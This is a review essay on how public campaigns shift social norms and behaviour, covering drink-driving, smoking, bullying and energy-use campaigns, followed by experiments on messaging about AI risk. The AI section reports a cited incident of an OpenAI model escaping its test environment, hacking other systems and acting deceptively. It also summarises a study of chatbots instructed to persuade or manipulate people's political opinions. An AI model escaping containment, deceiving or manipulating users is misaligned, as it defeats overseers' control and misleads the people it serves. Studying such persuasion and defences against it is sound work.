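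From these figures, Hall and Madsen estimate that the messages caused 2,600 extra crashes and 16 deaths a year in Texas, though they call this a rough calculation. The harm did not last beyond the campaign weeks, but drivers did not become more careful afterward. They also did not get used to the messages, which were still associated with more crashes five years after the program began.

### Distraction and its critics

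Hall and Madsen think the message distracted people when driving required their full attention. Several patterns fit this explanation. Crashes rose more when the death count in the message was higher, and rose most in January, just before the count was reset. The harm was concentrated on busy and complicated roads. Crashes between vehicles became more common but single-vehicle crashes did not, as one would expect if drivers were drifting slightly out of their lanes rather than losing control. When the count was low or the road was simple, the message may even have helped.

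Jerry Ullman, a Texas traffic engineer who wrote a commentary for *Science* with Susan Chrysler, praised the analysis but was not fully convinced. In the Michigan Department of Transportation podcast *New research yields surprises on traffic safety messages* (2022), he pointed out that the analysis covers one state and that the result could still reflect chance or an unmeasured factor. He also cited earlier research in which death statistics barely affected drivers' attitudes, partly because most people think they drive better than average. If death statistics have so little effect on drivers, it is odd that a larger number should do more harm.

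That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a message can distract people without changing their minds. Ullman offered such an explanation, noting that drivers have about eight seconds or less to read a sign while also watching the road, and that a number like 1,237 takes longer to absorb than a small one. On this view, the danger comes from the amount of information rather than the shock, so a long message about something harmless could be just as dangerous.

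Hall and Madsen also found that crashes across Texas were 2.0% higher in campaign weeks, a larger increase than the 1.36% near the signs. If the signs were the only cause, the increase should be greatest close to them. The two figures come from different comparisons, which may explain the gap, but campaign weeks may also have been slightly more dangerous for some other reason. The second explanation is less likely because the same weeks showed no increase before the program began, and roads leading up to a sign showed none during it.

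Evidence from other states supports Ullman's explanation better than the idea that safety messages are harmful in themselves. Cardazzi (2021), in *Messaging and Driving*, studied 352 signs in Virginia and found that crashes were no more frequent when the signs showed safety slogans than when they showed ordinary information such as travel times. Signs that switched between two or more pages of text did increase crashes over the next few kilometers, whatever the text was about. A Michigan study found that safety messages had no significant effect on crash rates, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Avoid Using Safety-Related Message Content on Dynamic Message Signs* (2022). Neither study repeats the Texas test, because Virginia's slogans were not death counts and Michigan showed its count only one day a month.

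Madsen objects to shocking drivers only while they are traveling at 70 miles an hour. In the same podcast, he describes wrecked cars on display at highway rest stops, each with the life story of the teenager who died in it. Parents can look at them, talk to their children and wait a few minutes before driving on. However, Madsen was speaking from personal experience, and many officials were just as confident in the death counts.

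## Studies that measure social norms directly

To measure social norms directly, researchers have to ask people what they think others do and approve of. Crash records can show that fewer people drove home drunk, but not whether they expected their friends to disapprove if they did. Much of this research concerns social norms marketing, campaigns that publish true figures about what most people do. Supporters argue that people overestimate how much their peers drink and drink more to keep up, so correct figures should lead them to drink less.

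### Montana's "most of us" campaign

From January 2002 to March 2003, advertisements in western Montana told people aged 21 to 34 that four out of five young adults in the state didn't drink and drive. In one, a man in a ski lodge explains that he and his friends take turns as the designated driver. *Effectiveness of social norms media marketing in reducing drinking and driving* (Perkins, Linkenbach and colleagues, 2010) compared 15 western counties with eastern counties that saw much less of the advertising, using telephone surveys of young adults before, during and after the campaign.

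| Share of young adults who | West, Nov. 2001 | West, June 2003 | East, Nov. 2001 | East, June 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the average person their age had driven soon after drinking | 91.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Thought most peers who drink almost always have a designated driver | 29.9% | 39.2% | 24.9% | 23.2% |
| Had driven soon after drinking themselves | 22.9% | 20.9% | 16.9% | 28.6% |
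| Always had a designated driver themselves | 41.7% | 46.4% | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| Supported a lower legal alcohol limit for drivers | 63.5% | 70.7% | 71.1% | 61.8% |

("Soon after drinking" means within an hour of having two or more drinks, at least once in the past month.)

The west improved on every measure relative to the east, although the change in beliefs about designated drivers narrowly missed statistical significance. But the campaign corrected the main false belief only slightly. By June 2003, 70% of young adults in the west could recall its message without prompting, yet 87% still thought the average person their age had driven soon after drinking, while only 21% said they had done so themselves.

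Most of the difference in behavior came from the east, where driving after drinking rose by 12 percentage points. Perkins and colleagues suspect that people drink and drive more in the warmer months, and that the campaign prevented this rise in the west. But the final figure for the east comes from only 162 people. When the researchers combined the June survey with one from March and adjusted for age, sex and other traits, the relative fall in driving after drinking was still significant, but the increase in people's own use of designated drivers was not.

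The organizers also removed or severely restricted frightening advertisements in the west, such as ones showing mangled cars or child-sized coffins, while the east continued to see them. The study therefore compares messages about norms with frightening messages rather than with no messages. The frightening advertisements may even have contributed to the worse results in the east, since NHTSA warns that such advertisements can increase the behavior they are meant to prevent.

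The evaluation was not independent, because Linkenbach had developed the method the campaign followed. In an earlier report, *Montana's MOST of Us Don't Drink and Drive Campaign*, Linkenbach and Perkins (2005) acknowledge that someone should check the self-reports against arrested drivers' blood alcohol or the number of deaths. The later paper adds only a weak check. Between 2001 and 2003, the share of crashes involving alcohol fell from 9.6% to 9.1% in the west and rose from 10.1% to 10.3% in the east.

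### Drinking norms on campus

Colleges have used social norms marketing more than anyone else. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) cites a 2002 survey of 746 American colleges and universities, nearly half of which had adopted it in some form to reduce binge drinking. A typical poster might tell students that most of them have four drinks or fewer at a party.

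In *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns*, DeJong, Schneider and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 18 colleges to run such a campaign or not, and surveyed students by mail at the start and three years later. Students at the campaign colleges gave lower estimates of how much other students drank, and they drank less themselves on all five reported measures. When the researchers adjusted for these estimates, the campaign's apparent effect on drinking shrank by 16% to 40%, so most of the effect may have come from something other than corrected beliefs about how much others drank.

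The same team repeated the trial at 14 other colleges. DeJong and colleagues (2009) found no significant effect on perceived or actual drinking, and called the result a replication failure. The second trial shows that three years of campaigning can fail to correct a perceived norm, but not that correcting one is useless.

The number of nearby bars may explain the difference. *Alcohol prevention on college campuses* (2011) combined 19,838 survey responses from all 32 colleges. The campaigns reduced three of four measures of drinking at colleges with fewer bars and other places to drink nearby, but had no effect at colleges with more. Students who regularly see crowded bars have good reason to doubt a poster about moderation. However, the researchers tested this explanation only after the second trial had failed, and the difference between the two kinds of college was clearly significant for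 just one of the four measures.

Some campuses may have ended up worse off. A Harvard team reported in 2003 that the campaigns had failed nationally and that alcohol abuse had risen by a few measures at some colleges that used them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Study: Campaign fails to curb college drinking*. Perkins and colleagues object that the Harvard evaluation didn't check whether students had seen the messages. That is a fair criticism, but a campaign also fails if students don't notice it.

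A 2015 review by Foxcroft and colleagues covers 70 randomized trials with 44,958 students. Most of the trials tested personal feedback, which tells each student how their drinking compares with other students'. Cochrane's *Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own* reports that after four months or more, students given information about norms had about 0.9 fewer drinks a week, from an average of 13.7. If 44% of students binge drink in a typical month, the information would reduce that to about 41%. The reviewers consider these effects too small to matter in practice and say that flaws in the trials may have exaggerated them.

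That judgment is a little harsh on personal feedback sent over the web, which costs almost nothing. The review found no effect of posters and other mass campaigns on how often students drank, but it had little evidence about them. *New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015), a post on a website devoted to the approach, points out that an earlier version of the review included only three studies of such campaigns.

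The method also needs a true norm worth advertising. In Wales, students drank less than their classmates believed, but their average drinking occasion still bordered on what the health service calls a binge. The designers of the campaign in *An exploratory cluster randomised trial of a university halls of residence* therefore left out the usual figures for how much students drank and told students only that they were overestimating how much their classmates drank.

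### Pulling people toward the average

A message about average behavior reaches people both above and below the average. Schultz and colleagues cite estimates that between a fifth and nearly half of college students underestimate how much their peers drink. Learning the true figure could encourage these students to drink more, and students who don't drink at all learn that this is unusual.

Researchers tested for this problem by studying household electricity use in San Marcos, California. They read the meters of 290 households and left a note on each door with the household's usage and the neighborhood average, which served as a descriptive norm. On a randomly chosen half of the notes, they added an injunctive norm by drawing a smiling face if the household had used less than average or a frowning face if it had used more.

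| Household and message | Daily use before (kWh) | Change in the first week | Change over the next three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average, figures only | 21.5 | −1.22 | −1.03 |
| Above average, figures and frown | 20.6 | −1.72 | −1.23 |
| Below average, figures only | 10.4 | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| Below average, figures and smile | 10.3 | +0.24 | +0.10 |

(Both changes are from the level before the notes. The last column leaves out households that moved between the above-average and below-average groups.)

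Households that had used little electricity increased their use by about 9% after receiving a note showing that their neighbors used more. When the note also had a smiling face on it, such households hardly changed their use.

Part of this pattern would have appeared without any notes, because unusually high or low readings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Every group received a note, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall among heavy users was due to this effect. The two groups of light users can still be compared with each other, because the effect should have raised both groups' readings equally. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference between them could be due to chance in the first week but was just large enough to be statistically significant over the next three weeks.

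Later trials with proper control groups provide stronger evidence that such comparisons work on average. In a retrospective on the experiment, Schultz and colleagues (2018) describe how the company Opower sent similar reports to millions of homes. Utilities often didn't send them to a randomly chosen group of customers, and the reports typically reduced electricity use by 2% to 5%. But one analysis found that some politically conservative households with high electricity use and no record of supporting environmental causes used more after receiving the reports. This may be because people don't want to resemble a group they don't identify with.

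In *Differential Effects of Exposure to Social Norms Campaigns*, Campo and Cameron (2006) showed messages about drinking norms to 393 students at two universities. Most students moved their estimates of the norm toward the published figure, but their attitudes changed only slightly, and not always in the desired direction.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

Campaigns can also show a norm in a story instead of stating it as a percentage. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) describes a yearlong experiment in Rwanda with a radio soap opera meant to promote reconciliation ten years after the genocide. The soap opera is about two villages in conflict. Its characters make friends across village lines, and two young people from opposite sides fall in love and start a peace movement.

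Paluck matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to hear this program. The others heard a soap opera about health. Every month, 40 adults in each community listened to four episodes together, as Rwandans often do. At the end of the year, researchers interviewed all 480 adults.

The listeners' beliefs about violence and trauma did not change as the program's writers had hoped. For example, they were no more likely than the control group to think that bystanders share responsibility for violence, and slightly less likely to think that people can recover from trauma. But they were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about painful experiences, and that trusting others isn't naive. They were also less likely to say they would advise their children to marry within their own group. Someone with a 50% chance of giving that advice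 would have had about a 40% chance after a year of listening.

The experiment is often cited for Paluck's conclusion that the program changed perceived norms but not personal beliefs. However, its questions don't clearly separate the two. One question, on whether people should stay silent when they disagree with someone, measured the listener's own view of how people ought to behave, and listeners weren't asked what their neighbors would approve of. The only question plainly about the community, on whether there was mistrust in it, showed no change. On some of the belief questions, both groups were already near the end of the scale and had little room to move.

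People's behavior in front of their neighbors is better evidence. At the end of the year, the researchers gave each community a stereo and recordings of the program, then quietly noted how people discussed sharing them. In the control communities, which had heard a health program, someone usually proposed giving the stereo to the local authority and everyone agreed. Listeners to the reconciliation drama argued more. Paluck counted seven dissenting opinions across their six communities and one across the six control communities. Speaking against the first proposal in public is risky where there is a strong norm against dissent, so the difference suggests that the drama's listeners expected less disapproval.

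Listening together may have been essential, because each person could see how the others reacted. Arias (2015) tested this idea in Mexico by delivering the same UNESCO message about violence against women either privately or in public. Arias found no evidence that private delivery worked, but public delivery increased both people's own rejection of such violence and their belief that others rejected it. A campaign may therefore do better by gathering people in a village hall than by reaching the same number alone on their phones.

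### Influential students in 56 schools

Teenagers may learn more about a norm from each other than from advertisements. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow tested this in the 2012–13 school year in 56 New Jersey middle schools with 24,191 students. They asked every student to name up to ten schoolmates they spent time with, and used the answers to map each school's friendships. They counted the 10% of students named most often as influential, including some who were often involved in conflicts.

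The researchers randomly chose half of the schools for a program against bullying and other conflict, and invited 20 to 32 randomly chosen students in each of those schools to take part. *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016), Princeton University's account of the trial, describes how these students put up bright posters with their own names and slogans, gave orange wristbands to schoolmates they saw helping someone, and held a one-day festival where they collected signatures for a promise to do something nice.

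The 30% in that title is wrong because Paluck and colleagues divided one rounded number by another. In a 2018 correction, they lowered the estimated fall in disciplinary reports to 25% and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant. Many descriptions of the trial still give the old figure and leave out the uncertainty.

Chance decided which students were invited, so some schools had more influential students in their group than others, and the effect was stronger in those schools. *Changing climates of conflict* (2016) used the map of friendships to trace how perceived norms spread, and reports that the influential students spread the view that conflict was less normal. Child and Family Blog's *Bullying at school can be reduced by half by influential students* reports that a student who had contact with one of them typically thought about 75% of schoolmates disapproved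 of conflict.

Disciplinary reports are an imperfect measure of conflict, because they would also fall if students became better at hiding fights. But this trial avoids the main weakness of the advertising experiments, which showed messages to scattered individuals whose friends had not seen them.

### When a court announces the norm

People can also learn what others approve of from laws and court rulings. In June 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry nationwide. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the decision. Respondents thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage than before the ruling, but their own opinions stayed the same.

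Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports that perceived support rose sharply right after the ruling, among both liberals and conservatives. It puts the rise at twice the growth in personal support over the previous 15 years. That is hard to believe if both figures are in percentage points, because personal support had grown by more than 20 points in that time.

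Everyone in the survey lived through the ruling, so there was no control group. The celebrations and news coverage that followed may have changed perceptions as much as the decision did. Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had also run a controlled experiment in which more than 1,600 people read different versions of an article about the coming decision (ABA Journal, *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*). Those who read that the court would probably rule in favor thought that others were more supportive, but they also became more supportive themselves. The evidence that a ruling changes perceived norms without changing attitudes therefore comes only from the survey.

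Other research suggests that it matters who makes the law. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* describes a study in which bias against gay people fell more sharply in states that had passed their own laws, though those states may also have been changing faster for other reasons. In Israel, news of the American ruling seems to have caused a backlash against homosexuality, according to *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges* (Turnbull-Dugarte, 2020), which compared people interviewed around the time of the decision. An American court has no authority over Israelis, and Israelis can learn little from its ruling about what their neighbors think.

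### Smoke-free laws and alcohol limits

Laws against smoking in public places probably both followed and strengthened disapproval of it. Politicians rarely ban a habit that most voters accept, so some disapproval usually has to come first. But many smokers came to support the bans only after they took effect. Ireland banned smoking in pubs in March 2004. In surveys by the International Tobacco Control project, support among Irish smokers for a complete ban in pubs rose from 13% before the law to 46% afterward.

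This is a change in personal attitudes toward a rule, not in a norm. But a ban also changes what people see. When nobody smokes in a pub, a customer who lights a cigarette is visibly breaking a shared rule, and others have a reason to object even if no inspector is present. A warning advertisement can't do this, because other customers can keep smoking. Researchers can't easily measure how much each cause contributed, because places that passed early laws often also had fewer smokers and more anti-smoking publicity.

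The Montana campaign offers some evidence that publicity can build support for a law. Support for lowering the legal alcohol limit rose by 7 percentage points in the west and fell by 9 in the east, although the campaign's main message was about what most people did. Montana did lower its limit, but probably not because of the campaign, since the federal government was threatening to withhold highway money from states that didn't.

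### Long-run disapproval and the designated driver

Disapproval of smoking has grown over the decades, but not steadily. In the late 1970s, about two thirds of American high school seniors told the Monitoring the Future survey that they disapproved of smoking a pack or more a day. The share rose to about three quarters, then fell to about two thirds by 1997, when teenage smoking was near its peak. Disapproval can weaken, then, even after many years of health warnings. It had begun to recover slightly before the national truth campaign started in 2000, and it passed 80% during the 2000s.

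Almost everyone in the United States now disapproves of drunk driving. In recent surveys by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, more than nine in ten drivers said that people important to them would disapprove of it. Yet up to a tenth admitted that they had driven in the past month when they might have been over the legal limit. When nearly everyone already expects disapproval, another advertisement about it can do little to change the norm.

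The designated driver became widely known in the United States partly through television drama. In 1988, the Harvard School of Public Health began persuading Hollywood studios and television networks to write the idea into their scripts. More than 160 prime-time programs mentioned it over the next four seasons. Viewers saw characters they liked treat it as ordinary behavior, much as Rwandan radio listeners later heard fictional villagers befriend people from the other side. The idea was also easy to accept because only one person in a group had to stay sober.

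The campaign probably helped make the term "designated driver" familiar and the practice respectable. Its effect on deaths is much harder to judge. The programs were broadcast nationwide, so there was no comparison area. By 1988, every state had also raised its drinking age to 21, many had passed stricter drunk-driving laws, and deaths among young drinking drivers had been falling for years. In Montana, people's beliefs about how often others used a designated driver changed more clearly than their own use did.

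### After a campaign stops

Very few of these researchers measured a norm a year or more after the campaign ended. The last Montana survey came three months after the main advertising stopped, while some posters and free broadcasts continued. In Rwanda, the interviews took place at the end of the year of listening, and Paluck left open whether the changes would last. She found that listeners had discussed the program with neighbors outside the experiment, and such conversations might sustain a new norm without the radio. The survey about the Supreme Court covered about five months. Unlike most advertisements, a court ruling stays in force, so people may keep inferring a norm from it.

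The longest-running evidence is about behavior. Schultz and colleagues describe a large randomized trial in which some households stopped receiving the electricity reports. About half of the savings disappeared, but these households still used less electricity than those that had never received a report. People may have remembered how they compared with their neighbors. They may also have formed habits or bought more efficient appliances, which would save electricity whatever the neighbors did. Researchers could have distinguished these explanations by asking both groups, in a short survey, how much electricity they thought their neighbors used and whether anyone would mind if they used more.

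## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Research on messages about AI risk is much newer than research on tobacco or drunk driving, and most of it measures what adults think minutes after reading a message. Researchers usually ask about concern or support for regulation, sometimes about willingness to act, and almost never about what people believe others think.

### The messages people choose

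*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future). Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

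Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The random selection kept any message from being compared mainly with weak ones. But the study did not assign people to read about different themes, and it had no control group. Its results therefore show which messages people found more compelling, but not whether any message changed concern, policy support, behavior or norms.

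The message people rate highest can easily differ from the one that persuades the most people. Suppose 80% of people already worry that AI will take jobs and 30% worry about extinction. Most would probably choose the message about jobs. But if that message raised worry about jobs only from 80% to 81%, and the message about extinction raised worry about extinction from 30% to 40%, the extinction message would have persuaded ten times as many people.

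Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of six themes, although the paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could lower its average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. The focus groups also give a reason to doubt that messages about jobs would lead to political action. Participants cared a lot about work, but they often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

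Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of extinction might fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The message test did not check any of these explanations. If the first is right, many people will dismiss a frightening message, which researchers can test by showing one to a randomly chosen group.

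### Warnings that change minds

A master's dissertation at the University of Oxford tested articles about AI catastrophes on 1,200 Americans. It randomly divided them between a control group and three groups that each read a different article. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about reducing the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest answer on a seven-point scale for existential risk, and 9% gave the highest answer, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, but on the whole they did not dismiss it.

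All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that hope builds more support for regulation than fear does. Support for a proposed six-month pause in some AI development rose most after the frightening article. The frightening and hopeful articles each slightly increased people's intentions to read or talk about the risks.

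The dissertation measured concern, policy support and intentions, but not behavior or norms. It used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone may explain the results. The author calls the work "highly imperfect" and regrets testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, a much smaller pilot with 100 participants, also found that short explanations raised concern and support for regulation.

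For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 Americans between January and May 2026, before and after they read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic AI risks. Afterward, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The evidence for this change was very strong, with a Bayes factor of 147,324, meaning the data fit a change that many times better than no change. The Bayes factor doesn't measure how large the change was.

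The readers also lost some faith in safety testing. This result is weaker because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the change may have come from the questions rather than the reading. The same problem affects the result on humans losing control of AI, which was inconclusive. If warnings do make people doubt that testing works, they could weaken support for laws that require it, but the researchers did not ask about policy.

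In the main experiment, another 718 people read neutral descriptions of AI systems. Some descriptions used human terms (the models "think" and "make decisions") and others didn't. The wording made little difference to people's views.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, based on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

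The mean estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this may overstate the change, because people chose between seven ranges and the researchers recorded each answer as the middle of its range. If the median estimate moved from 59% to 61%, the recorded median would jump by 20 points. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

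Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. The 15 people who had heard a little about it raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by three. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. However, attendees reported their familiarity only after the event, and the talk could have changed how much they thought they had known.

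This is weak evidence about the public. People chose to attend, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison, including any who left early because they were unconvinced. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The survey measured concern and priorities on one evening, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

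### Why the results can all hold

The dissertation compared readers with people who had read no article, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages only with each other. Their conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme goes beyond their evidence, because a message about extinction can do worse than one about jobs and still worry people more than no message would. To support it, they would need to randomly assign people to read a message about jobs, a message about extinction or a neutral text, and then compare what people do.

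The audiences and the amount of material also differed. Survey panelists read a sentence, while Harvard attendees had set aside an evening for the subject and heard an hour of argument. People who see an ad are much more like the panelists, and they can also scroll past the message.

Perceived risk and support for regulation can also change independently. A frightened reader may doubt that any law would help, and a more hopeful reader may see less danger but think action is more worthwhile. In the dissertation, people who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it. That comparison wasn't randomized, but such a link would explain how a hopeful article could raise support without raising fear as much.

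Recent focus groups suggest that a warning of catastrophe can also be made more concrete. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

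The second script replaced the executives with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, future catastrophes no longer seemed implausible to them.

Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figures, and without a control group it can't isolate the cause. The second script also included an acknowledgment that the risks sound like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Still, the result fits the idea that people respond to dangers they can picture. Campaigners also may not always need to convince people of catastrophic risk, because participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether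 or not they worried about a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific rules to the general idea of "more regulation".

### Whether existential warnings distract from present harms

Critics of warnings about existential risk from AI often argue that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Randomly assigned groups each read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The table compares the group that read about existential risks with the control group.

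| What people rated | Scale | First experiment to ask | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

(An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.)

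The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harm was the 0.42-point fall in its perceived impact, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment can rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales, so any such distraction is probably small.

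People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. This is consistent with Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking of themes, even though the headlines about existential risk did change opinions.

However, people can rate two dangers as serious without having to choose between them. Distraction matters most when time or money is limited, as when a legislature can pass only one AI bill this year. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether existential warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. Five headlines also can't show the effect of years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi offered some participants a petition for responsible AI development, but they based their conclusion on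 the ratings, which measure concern, not behavior or norms.

### AI as progress or peril

Very short messages seem to do little. In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues randomly showed 1,936 US adults a sentence about AI improving lives, a sentence about AI possibly ending humanity, both or neither (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). They then measured support for developing and funding AI and opposition to banning it, on a combined scale from 0 to 4.

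Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50, which was not significantly different from either group. Pictures alone had no clear effect but seemed to matter when combined with the text. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence came with images of the assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) when the frightening one came with killer robots from films.

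Longer texts may have larger effects. In May 2024, other researchers gave some of 3,165 Americans a mock news article of just over 400 words about AI's benefits or its risks, and concluded that such framing strongly influences beliefs about AI and support for developing it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes randomized tests of short messages about biased AI, conducted with 7,867 US adults. The tests measured understanding and policy support. They ended in March 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, so people who now use AI every day might react differently.

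*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI saving energy, to read about AI consuming it, or to read nothing.

| Outcome | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
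| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI-enabled thermostat | +11.2 | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Intention to use AI in the future | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

(Points of difference from people who read nothing. Beliefs, support for rules and thermostat preferences were measured from −100 to 100.)

The negative text changed beliefs about five times as much as it changed support for regulation, so a campaign that measured only beliefs would have greatly overestimated its effect on policy support. The effect on support is also uncertain, because Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, and the result would narrowly miss significance with the usual two-sided test. The control group already favored stricter rules, with an average of 42 points.

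The positive text was about energy-saving technology in buildings, the same subject as the subsidies and thermostats, while the negative text was about AI in general. This may explain why the positive text had more influence on those two outcomes. The negative text also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, so a message about one harm can affect opinions about others. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

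For products and future use, the experiment measured only people's intentions, not their behavior. It did not measure norms either, although it would have been easy to ask people whether they thought their friends would disapprove of wasteful uses of AI.

### A warning before a persuasive conversation

Some education about AI aims to make people more careful users rather than supporters of regulation. Educators often call this AI literacy, but researchers have not agreed on what it should include, according to CNTI's *AI Literacy & Communication*. It could teach people that a chatbot's answers may be designed to change their minds.

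Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a few-sentence warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political issue before and after a conversation of at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change it. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the warning first.

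In the first experiment, on housing policy, the warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, on 15 issues, the reduction was 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Also telling some people in the second experiment which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference, so just knowing that it might have a motive seems to have been enough to reduce its influence.

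Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). That figure depends on how much weight each experiment and issue gets. The average reduction was about 2 points, while opinions in the control groups moved by about 8 points on average, which suggests a cut of about a quarter. By either calculation, warnings clearly reduced the change in opinion but did not eliminate it.

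Trust in generative AI in general fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. The confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 2.4 points. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that people still trusted accurate answers. Every chatbot in the experiments was set up to persuade people, so the warning was always justified. A person who rejected everything the chatbot said would have looked well protected, just as a person who rejects every headline would do well on a media literacy test that contains only false ones.

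That matters because chatbots can also persuade people of true claims, for instance by answering a conspiracy theorist's arguments. The same warning might make the conspiracy theorist less willing to listen. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that this still needs to be tested. Researchers could give some participants a chatbot that offers accurate, balanced information and check whether the warning makes people less likely to learn from it.

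Some people may also have reported a smaller change because they had just read that the chatbot might manipulate them and did not want to look gullible. A second survey a few weeks later would show whether the protection lasted. The experiments measured political opinions and trust in AI, but not norms. The first experiment also measured which of two charities people chose to receive a donation.

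### Petitions in three countries

Only one of the larger experiments followed up with participants weeks later and also gave them something real to sign. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of three versions of a fictional politician's statement about AI, automation and the economy, or to a control group that read no statement. One version promised new jobs, one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and one balanced the two.

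In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The warning about jobs raised this by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced statement raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. When people then picked from a list of specific policies, support for regulation, redistribution and education rose by similar small amounts whichever statement they had read, even the optimistic one. Reading anything about AI may have made people favor action, which is a problem for the many experiments in this field whose control group reads nothing.

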